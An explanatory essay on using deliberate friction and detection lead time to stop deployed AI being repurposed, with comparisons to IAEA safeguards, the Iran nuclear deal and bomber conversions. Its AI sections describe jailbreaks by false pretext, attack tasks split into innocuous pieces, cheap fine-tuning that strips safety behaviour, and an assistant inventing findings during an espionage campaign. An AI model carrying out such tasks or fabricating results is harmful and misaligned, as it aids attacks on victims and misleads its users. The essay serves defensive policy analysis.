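# Deliberate friction and visible lead time as safeguards against repurposing deployed AI

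## What it means to repurpose a deployed AI

Repurposing a deployed AI system means switching it from the use its maker released it for, or an authority approved it for, to a harmful one. Many safeguards aim to prevent this entirely. Deliberate friction and visible lead time have a more modest goal. The people who build and run AI systems would make the change slow and noticeable, so that someone else has time to intervene. Nuclear inspectors and export-licensing offices have used similar approaches for decades, but the application to AI is newer and much less settled.

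### A coding assistant becomes a break-in tool

Claude Code is a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the assistant writes, runs and corrects the software largely by itself. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using it for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used the assistant to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

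Claude was trained to avoid this kind of work, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and wanted help with defensive tests. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Most of the other tools were open-source programs that security testers use every day. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to exploring the target's internal network, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading and approving its work.

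The pretext worked long enough for the campaign to begin. The persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days investigating the operation's extent, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities.

Claude's errors did slow the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Nobody had designed this obstacle, and a more reliable model would remove it.

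This account is the company's own, and it covers only what passed through its own service. But such cases are no longer rare. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, and found that 80% of them had misused Claude Code. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the share may not hold for misuse in general. The espionage group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, about as many as dozens of accounts that they rated medium-risk, so a reviewer who only counted techniques would have seen little to distinguish it. It differed from those accounts in the surrounding software, which chained the steps together.

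### Three routes

There are three ways to repurpose a deployed AI. The espionage group used one of them when it persuaded the assistant to go beyond its limits, without altering the model. Someone can also retrain the model, or run a copy of it where the provider can't control it.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. With a hosted model, often called a closed model, the provider keeps the weights on computers it controls. Customers send requests and receive answers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

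**Retraining.** Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its house style. The same process can train a model to stop refusing requests, or make it better at a harmful job. It doesn't always require access to the weights, because some providers sell a fine-tuning API, a service in which the customer supplies the examples and the provider does the training. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, cites work in which ten harmful examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour from a commercial hosted model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), removing safeguards costs far less once the weights are public, and nobody can undo it.

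**Unlocking** a model means getting it to do something its provider has barred, without changing its weights. The two main safeguards against this are training the model to refuse and, in some cases, adding a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. It can be technically elaborate, but a plausible story is often enough. For *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When the testers kept the technical content of a request but changed the stated reason from an open wish to do harm to research, the share of requests the models went along with rose from 17 to 42 percent. The report treats its figures as lower bounds because the testers asked single questions, with no follow-up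 and no attempt at a jailbreak.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and that current safeguards have to infer both from text the requester wrote. A stated reason therefore matters a great deal. An attacker can invent the context, or split a plainly harmful question into mundane ones that no provider could refuse without turning away honest users, and the espionage group did both. Some providers therefore reserve their stronger functions for people whose identity they have checked, in which case an attacker taking this route may use a false or borrowed identity.

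**Running a copy elsewhere.** Most safeguards on a hosted model depend on the provider standing between the user and the weights, and no provider does so when a copy runs on someone else's machine. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), anyone with the weights can switch off add-on guard models with almost no effort. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) recall in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that deleting a few lines of code was enough to disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The copy may come from a public download, from theft, or from someone who had the weights legitimately and moved them. Its holder can also retrain it in private and without time pressure, and no one can recall it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites can stop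 many casual users by taking a model down, but a motivated user will find a copy that somebody saved.

### Who might do it

How much each route matters depends on who is trying to use it. The least equipped is the ordinary customer, who has an account and no special skill, but that may be enough. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports on a beginner who breached 14 companies by having two commercial coding agents do the routine work.

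Skilled criminal groups use the same products. The News International's *Russian hackers turn Cursor AI coding tool into cyber weapon* (2026) describes one that turned another coding assistant against seven companies, including a Belgian chemical company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that technical sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. A single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Like several of the criminals, this person used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, and rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

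An insider already has legitimate access, perhaps to the weights themselves, and copying files may be part of the job, whereas someone stealing the weights from outside has to break in. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

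The provider, by contrast, could exempt itself from every safeguard described so far, because it holds the weights, writes the classifier's rules, decides which customers to trust and keeps the logs.

Governments may fill several of these roles, as the espionage case shows, and they may also own AI systems. Anderljung and Hazell cite the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition and predictive policing, technologies that have been used to persecute the Uyghur population. Whether a given instance counts as repurposing depends on what the system was first approved for, and here the government itself may give that approval.

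| Actor | Retrain it | Unlock barred functions | Run a copy elsewhere | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Through a fine-tuning API, or on downloaded weights | By jailbreak or pretext | Open weights only | The provider, if it hosts the model |
| Skilled criminal group | Same as a customer | Also through stolen accounts and keys | Open weights only, short of theft | The provider, the account's real owner, victims |
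| Insider | If the job gives access to the weights | By changing settings or permissions | By taking the weights out | Colleagues, internal security staff |
| Thief of the weights | Yes, after the theft | By removing safeguards from the copy | Yes | The provider during the theft; afterwards perhaps only victims |
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own staff, and auditors if it admits them |
| Government | On systems it owns, or on open weights | As a customer, or by pressing the provider | Yes, if it holds weights | The provider, courts or legislators, other states |

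The last column has less in it towards the bottom because nobody can watch a provider the way a provider can watch its customers, unless someone arranges it.

### Slow, conspicuous and auditable

Friction is anything deliberately added to make a harmful use require more time, money, skill or permission. Examples include a waiting period before a customer may use a new function and a training method that makes safeguards harder to remove. A conversion is conspicuous when outsiders can observe at least one step and tell it apart from ordinary use. It is auditable when it leaves an audit trail, a record of who changed or used the system that those people cannot secretly alter. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others, though people tend to want all three and speak as if it did.

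Friction that slows a conversion gives outsiders no time to respond if the conversion is secret. Researchers are trying to build safeguards so deeply into open weights that removing them would take an effort closer to full retraining than to brief fine-tuning, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that robust versions have proved hard to achieve. Even if one worked, and a group spent four months removing it on its own machines, outsiders would learn nothing during that time because, as *Guardrails Under Test* stresses, a private copy involves no account, no logging and no provider that could withdraw access.

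Repurposing can also be fast and public. People have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release and posted the results on the sites that carry the originals, often labeled as stripped. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where many developers share their work. But there is no audit trail once someone downloads a file, so the label shows that a stripped model exists but not who is running it. Noticing a conversion also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others stayed up.

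Records can also go unread. In 2026 criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took an AI API key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Usage records of the kind that providers keep for billing would have grown throughout those weeks. Such records don't slow anything down, and they alert no one unless somebody reads them and questions the volume. Anthropic explains that activity under a stolen key appears to belong to the key's legitimate owner, so even a careful reader would have had to work out that the customer was a victim.

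Prevention, unlike friction, tries to make the harmful use impossible. Anderljung and Hazell divide measures against misuse by where they act: on the capabilities that a misuser needs, on the harm as it spreads, or on the response afterwards. Removing sexual images from an image generator's training data is prevention that acts on capabilities, because it makes the model bad at producing such images. Friction also acts on capabilities, but it leaves them in place and makes them harder to use. Conspicuous steps and audit trails work indirectly, by giving other people information they can use to cut off access in time or find the culprit later.

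Whether a safeguard prevents misuse or only slows it depends on the adversary. A classifier that permanently stops an amateur may delay an expert for only an afternoon. Once someone has found a way around a safeguard, its remaining value is the delay it still imposes, and that delay helps only if somebody learns of the attempt while it lasts. Lead time is the part of the conversion still to come when someone able to act finds out. The question is whether people can build AI deployments in which every workable route to harm requires slow, conspicuous and auditable steps, with enough lead time for that person to stop the conversion or limit its effects. The answer may differ for a customer with a jailbreak, a stranger with a downloaded file and a government with its own servers.

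## How lead time is measured

To measure lead time, start a clock when someone decides to repurpose a system. The reading when the system works for the harmful use is the conversion time. The reading when somebody able to act learns of the attempt is the detection time. The difference is the lead time, and the safeguard works if the response fits inside it:

conversion time − detection time ≥ response time

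Misuse counts as detected only when someone who can act on it knows about it. An unread log does not count, and neither does an alarm that reaches an engineer with no authority to close the account. Response time begins at detection and covers confirming the alarm, agreeing on a remedy and carrying it out.

Suppose a conversion takes ten days and a regulator learns of it on day eight, which leaves two days of lead time. If engineers make the early, private steps take ten days longer, the regulator learns of it on day eighteen and still has two days. Delay adds lead time only if it comes after the first conspicuous step. Making a step on day two of the original schedule conspicuous would give the regulator eight days without slowing the conversion. This is one reason arms-control negotiators have wanted weapons whose purpose is visible from the outside.

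Lead time also cannot exceed conversion time, no matter how good detection is, so a response that takes a week will always come too late if conversion takes a day.

### The inspectors' deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its stated objective is "timely detection". A group of technical advisers defined that phrase numerically in 1977, and the agency still uses many of the numbers they chose (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

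The basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

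The agency then estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the worst case, in which the workshops exist, the staff have practised on substitute metals, and the non-nuclear parts are ready. The estimate is narrower than conversion time as defined above because it leaves out transport and final assembly and counts from when the material goes missing rather than from when the government decides to take it.

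The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* also lists detection goals, the longest times that should pass before inspectors notice a diversion. Subtracting these from the conversion times gives the lead time in the worst case, when inspectors take all the time allowed.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) | Worst-case lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
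| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month | About −3 weeks |
| The same in compounds or unused fuel | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | −3 weeks to −9 days |
| The same in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months | −2 months to zero |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year | −9 months to zero |

No row has a positive number in the last column. The 2001 edition's general rule was that detection time should roughly match conversion time, so lead time is about zero even when inspectors meet the rule. Cochran found the conversion estimate of 7 to 10 days realistic, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he objected that he could not see why the detection goal for the same material was a month, and he thought both periods were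 far too short for diplomacy. The parts would be ready before the agency's staff could finish a report to its governing board and the board could report to the UN Security Council.

A partial defence is that few governments have every workshop ready and tested, and building them takes time and may attract attention. Inspectors may also arrive well before the deadline, although a careful diverter would act the day after they leave. Even then, inspectors may miss a diversion. In 2001 the agency planned its material accounting around a 90 percent chance of catching a diversion where it wanted high assurance, and 20 percent where it accepted low assurance. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent or less, because inspectors have to investigate every apparent loss.

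The latest edition, from 2022, keeps the significant quantities and conversion times but no longer lists the fixed goals. The agency now designs its inspections country by country. The monthly interval is still used, however. Iran International reported in September 2025 that standard practice called for inspectors to verify Iran's most highly enriched uranium every 30 days.

### A year for Iran

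Negotiators tried to create a large, positive lead time in the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. They measured breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium, enriched to about 90 percent, for one bomb. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed. The text in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015) allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, using 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas.

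A simplified calculation shows where the time came from. It follows *Coming Up Short*, an online essay on breakout scenarios, but holds the number of centrifuges fixed. The target is 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent. Centrifuges neither create nor destroy uranium-235, so the feed needed for each kilogram of product depends only on the concentrations going in and coming out. With feed at 3.67 percent and waste at 1.5 percent, it is

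(90 − 1.5) ÷ (3.67 − 1.5) ≈ 41 kg,

or roughly 1,000 kg for the bomb. Iran would hold 300 kg and have to make the other 700.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 4.7 SWU per kilogram of product, so the missing 700 kg takes about 3,300 SWU. Enriching the full 1,000 kg from there to 90 percent takes only about 1,000 SWU more. An IR-1 centrifuge does about 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, so 5,060 of them would need a little over ten months for both steps.

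Before the deal, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1s and had ample low-enriched uranium. Changing one limit at a time gives these results:

| Centrifuges | Ample uranium at 3.67 percent | Only 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 5,060 | 2.4 months | 10.2 months |

Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, while limiting the stock of low-enriched uranium more than quadruples it. The stock matters so much because it is "stored enrichment work", a phrase the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) borrows from two physicists. The Iran nuclear deal removed most of that stock.

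Official estimates were longer than these. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives two to three months before the interim agreement of 2013 and about twelve months under the 2015 deal. Technicians would need time to reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment, and some centrifuges would break. The 300 kg limit also applied to uranium hexafluoride gas, and that much gas contains only about 200 kg of uranium. However, Iran could have shortened the time by installing more centrifuges during the attempt. *Coming Up Short* assumes about 340 more a month and estimates nine months, not counting the time for reconnection.

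These limits made conversion take longer, and the deal's monitoring helped inspectors detect it sooner, through a long-term IAEA presence, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment in real time. If inspectors had noticed a breakout within its first two weeks, about eleven months of the year needed for conversion would have been lead time.

### What the year left out

Breakout time covers only the production of material for a bomb, and building one takes other work too. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that when the talks ended, US intelligence thought this remaining work would also take Iran a year, though Iran could do it while enriching uranium. One bomb would also be of little use. FPRI pointed out before the deal that Iran would need a test to prove its design, which would use up its only bomb. For a deterrent, it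 would want enough uranium for at least two or three bombs.

These omissions make the breakout figure too short, which the Arms Control Association considers dangerous. If officials treat the end of breakout as the last moment to intervene, they may order a military strike when they still have months to negotiate.

The figure errs in the unsafe direction because it is based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence thought a "sneak-out" through secret facilities more likely. Cochran cites an estimate that a secret plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, about the same as Iran's permitted 5,060 IR-1s, would occupy some 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Such a plant would still need uranium and centrifuges, so the negotiators extended monitoring to the supply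 chain. Inspectors would track Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20. To supply a secret plant, Iran would then have to divert material from a monitored source or set up a secret source as well.

Iran might also have moved too gradually for anyone to call it a breakout. FPRI described a "creepout" in which the government blames a broken conversion plant or a late shipment while its stock rises past the limit. Under the lead-time condition, this step would be visible but not conspicuous, because inspectors would see the stock growing but could not tell at first whether the cause was a breakdown or a bomb programme.

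The remaining doubt is about what response a year's notice allows. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, has written that the year was meant to leave time for an international response. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, argued that a year was too short for new sanctions to work, so the benchmark depended on the threat of force. They traced the benchmark to a 2014 interview in which Gary Samore, who had recently left the White House, said that a year's notice would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility". FPRI thought bombing would take only a few weeks and doubted that Iran would negotiate halfway through a breakout. It also suggested that a short breakout time might deter Iran better, because Iran's leaders would expect an immediate attack.

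In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé (Ikle, 1960) examined why the risk of detection may not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. Roberts (2001) revisited the argument after the Cold War in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He added that when a treaty has many members, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours, which leaves the other members little reason to help enforce it. He observed that Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments little interest in Iraq's. Response time therefore depends partly on whether the people who receive the warning can agree to act, and no lead time is long enough if they never do.

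### The year runs out

The United States announced in May 2018 that it would withdraw from the deal. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits step by step, notifying the IAEA beforehand. By June 2020, estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as a week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

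Inspectors still had regular, frequent access to Iran's enrichment programme before June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. The governments concerned had years of warning that breakout time was shrinking, but they did not agree on a way to restore it.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Conversion time has grown since the first strikes, which lengthens lead time, but the inspectors' detection time has also grown, which shortens it. Middle East Eye (2026), citing Reuters, reports a US intelligence assessment that Iran would need about a year to build a bomb, compared with three to six months before the first strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) describes a near-total loss of monitoring.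 Inspectors can no longer verify the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran had when the first strikes began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know in November exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

Spy agencies have filled part of the gap. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* cites a press report that the United States and Israel were watching the uranium stored at Isfahan and were highly confident of detecting any attempt to move it. That may give those two governments a short detection time. Everyone else would have to trust their account. Roberts noted in 2001 that many US allies distrusted American evidence of treaty violations.

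A new deal could not easily restore the year of lead time, because Iran has learned to build better centrifuges and install them faster, and a deal cannot remove that skill. *Coming Up Short* estimates that the 2015 limits would now give four to five months. Removing every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium would give six or seven, assuming Iran can still install machines at its 2025 pace.

### A breakout time for AI

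The same condition applies to AI, although the quantities are harder to estimate. Nobody has defined an AI equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, such as a test score above which a model becomes usable for a particular attack. The weights of a finished model also store the work of months of computing, much as enriched uranium stores the work of enrichment. Someone who retrains the model doesn't have to repeat that work, so they start in roughly the same position as a country that already has a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

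A September 2026 proposal applies the Iran benchmark to a pause in the development of stronger AI. It measures how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the strongest permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. Repurposing starts from a system that people already use, so it usually takes far less time. But the proposal is a serious attempt to set a limit on AI in units of time.

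The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years, ending when an AI can either improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The figure includes a large margin for error, since aiming for three years might yield only one, and aiming for one might yield only four months. An authority would limit both the capability of permitted models and the number of advanced chips anyone may hold, and it could tighten one limit to compensate for a looser one. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority might lower the permitted capability level and order the deletion of models above it.

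By the proposal's estimate, AI was only one to two years from full self-improvement when the proposal was published. The strongest existing models would already have breached the limit, and their owners would have to destroy the weights. Even then, a rogue team could start from the best open-weight model, because copies of it would survive.

The comparison with uranium is flawed because AI progress speeds up as capability grows. Better models help researchers build the next ones, so the last stages are the quickest. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has four equal stages of capability, each taking half as long as the one before: eight months, four, two and one. A limit set halfway in capability would leave a lead time of three months out of fifteen.

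Uranium is closer to AI in this respect than it first appears, because about nine-tenths of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it is enriched to just under 20 percent. By the Washington Institute's figures, a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 170 separative work units starting from natural uranium but only 18 starting from that level. But physics fixes the schedule for uranium, and an analyst with inspectors' data can calculate it. In a secret AI project, the permitted models would do some of the research themselves, and nobody can say in advance how much time they would save. A wide margin is a sensible response to that uncertainty, though there is little evidence that a factor of three is wide enough.

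Copying is the more serious problem for repurposing. A government that diverts 25 kg of uranium leaves a gap in the accounts that inspectors are trained to look for, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Each copy also costs almost nothing, whereas a second bomb needs another 25 kg of uranium and most of the same work again. Once one group has retrained a model and posted the result, everyone else's conversion time falls to the time it takes to download it. A safeguard may therefore provide lead time only against the first group.

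### Hours to retrain, days to respond

In this example, which uses invented figures, a customer of a fine-tuning provider decides to train the provider's model for a harmful job. The customer spends six hours preparing examples, three training the model and three testing the result, so conversion takes twelve hours. An automatic scan flags the examples at hour seven, an hour after the upload, and alerts an analyst authorized to cancel the job. The analyst normally needs two days to review a case. The table shows what happens when the provider changes one of these figures.

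| Arrangement | Conversion | Detection | Lead time | Response | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours | 48 hours | No |
| Detection at the moment of decision | 12 hours | 0 | 12 hours | 48 hours | No |
| Three-day hold before the customer can use the model | 84 hours | 7 hours | 77 hours | 48 hours | Yes |
| Automatic suspension when the scan raises a flag | 12 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours | Minutes | Yes |

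Better detection alone would not fix the original arrangement, because even perfect detection leaves only twelve hours. The three-day hold works because it comes after the scan. Three days spent waiting for an account, before the customer uploads anything, would delay the harm without giving the analyst more time. The hold can also fail over a weekend. If a flag arrives on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday, the 48 hours become 96, and the model is released before they end. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents can be too long for the same reason. If a deadline runs to several days, a regulator who learns of the case on the last day can't stop a conversion that took twelve hours.

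Automatic suspension saves the most time because no human has to decide first. It also cuts off every honest customer whose examples the scan flags. At 10,000 jobs a week and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about 100 customers would lose access each week until someone reviewed their cases.

Suppose the customer does the same twelve hours of work on a downloaded open-weight model, without going through a provider. If the first sign is a victim's complaint three weeks after the work began, the lead time is minus 20.5 days.

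## How weapons stockpiles were made slow and visible to convert

The idea of lead time is almost as old as nuclear weapons. In March 1946, less than eight months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a plan for international control of atomic energy. Under-secretary of state Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible, David Lilienthal led the technical panel, and physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of the text. According to the State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an effective system must provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act. In the terms used here, the panel wanted conspicuous steps and a lead time at least as long as the response time.

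### A mine as a red light

The panel did not think inspectors could provide such signals on their own. Plutonium from a reactor can fuel power stations or bombs, and for most of the process the only difference is what the owner intends. So the panel sorted activities by what they made physically possible. The State Department report classified an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the uranium, producing plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, and building the weapon. An international authority would own and run all dangerous activities. Governments and companies could do the rest, including work with medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations, under light supervision.

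This monopoly would also make violations easier to recognise. Any mine not run by the authority would be a violation whatever its purpose, so the panel called such a mine a ["red light"](#). Inspectors would not have to work out what the ore was for, as they would if any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes.

 The rule makes the mine conspicuous without changing anything physical, because it removes the ordinary use that could serve as cover (State Department).

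The panel also planned for the possibility that a government would seize the authority's plants on its territory. The State Department report estimates that the government would then need a year or more to build a militarily important number of bombs. The authority would keep its stocks small and spread its plants among countries, so that a seizure would immediately alarm the other nations and leave them with similar plants of their own.

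The technical failure was in "denaturing", which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element to spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable as reactor fuel. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so recovering the pure material would take a separation plant like those built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the war. To divert fuel from a "safe" power reactor to weapons, a government would have to shut down the reactor, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The panel estimated that this would take two or three years.

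Twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, qualified the claim within two weeks. In a State Department press release of 9 April 1946, they estimated that a country would need one to three years to build and use separation plants, but only some months if the plants were already running. They thought it unwise to count on even a year unless other nations could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

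Denaturing worked less well for plutonium, because a bomb-maker might not have to remove the denaturant at all. Plutonium-240, which builds up in power reactors, tends to set off a simple bomb too early. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) notes that weapons scientists had proposed designs to overcome this before the first nuclear test in 1945, and proved them in tests later that decade. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, with a yield below 20 kilotons, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The Department will not disclose the isotopic mix, so the test doesn't show how much plutonium-240 a bomb can tolerate. Reactor-grade plutonium is also more radioactive, which makes weapons harder to design and build, but this is a much smaller obstacle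 than the one the panel had described.

Denatured uranium has proved a more lasting safeguard. Nobody can make a practical bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further, and the 2015 limits on Iran relied on that. Further enrichment took less time once compact centrifuges replaced plants on the scale of Oak Ridge. The panel had warned that the bulk of those plants was "not a law of nature" and that the line between safe and dangerous would move.

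The plan failed for political reasons. The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to admit inspectors before American bombs were given up, and wanted no country to be able to veto punishments for violations. The Soviet government, which was racing to build a bomb, refused.

### Bombers that satellites could tell apart

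Later negotiators dealt with weapons that governments already owned and meant to keep. In the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers and bombers. Each would verify the other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. But an aircraft built as a bomber can also serve as a tanker, and the two versions may look identical from above.

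The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) counts every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it has "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate it cannot perform a bomber's mission. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Myasishchev tankers in this way within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, though both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits.

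For existing heavy bombers, negotiators accepted a weaker standard, under which any difference visible from outside could distinguish those with long-range cruise missiles from those without. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, the US Air Force added small extensions called strakelets to the wing roots of B-52Gs that carried the missiles, so that satellites could recognise them. Strakelets play no part in launching a missile, so an air force could cheat by secretly equipping a bomber without adding them, and the other side would mistake it for one without cruise missiles. A functional difference, such as a missing bomb bay, also delays conversion because it takes real work to reverse.

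The presumption also covered weapons. Once either side had tested a cruise missile beyond 600 km, every missile of that type counted as long-range, so the other side did not have to establish each missile's range or its owner's plans for it.

### Cutting, welding and bolting

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required actual cuts. The US Air Force chopped up hundreds of B-52s at a base in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open so that satellites could count them, which made the cuts impossible to reverse quietly. The government preferred to convert weapons that were worth keeping for conventional war. Technicians welded metal sleeves into the points where B-1B bombers would have carried nuclear cruise missiles, and removed the electrical connectors that nuclear weapons needed.

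New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the second limit guards against breakout, because a government with many idle launchers could quickly arm them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the two sides also kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, notified each other of changes, and used inspections to check the entries.

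The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use and disabled four launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, 56 in all, to fit under the limits, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*. Russia objected in 2018 that it could not confirm that the bombers and tubes could no longer be used for nuclear weapons.

*New START controversies* (2018), from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website that tracks Russia's arsenal, is the most detailed public account of the dispute. The Navy apparently removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube, then bolted the covers shut. Someone could unbolt the covers and refit the generators. On the bombers, much seemed to depend on a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft.

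The US government replied that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible. While the treaty remained in force, Russian inspectors could check that the tubes were still disabled. Russia pointed to the requirement that the other side be able to confirm the result. If a procedure was ambiguous, the converting side had to demonstrate it, but the other side did not have to find the demonstration convincing.

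The site's author first thought Russia probably had a point and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He softened this view after finding that the treaty's protocol offered a choice of procedures, including removing the gas generator. He also understood that the rules were looser partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversions under the earlier treaty. Cheap conversions are often cheap to reverse, so Russia's wish to save money may have contributed to its later complaint.

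The US reply was reasonable in 2018, but it depended on inspections continuing. Both sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records that the United States stopped sharing updated data in March 2023 and began withholding notifications that June. The treaty expired in February 2026.

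By then the US government had openly prepared to reverse the bomber conversions. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, roughly $150,000 each, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024). The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* notes that a law of December 2024 authorised the work if the treaty lapsed. After the treaty lapsed, the Air Force said it was ready to restore the whole fleet if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

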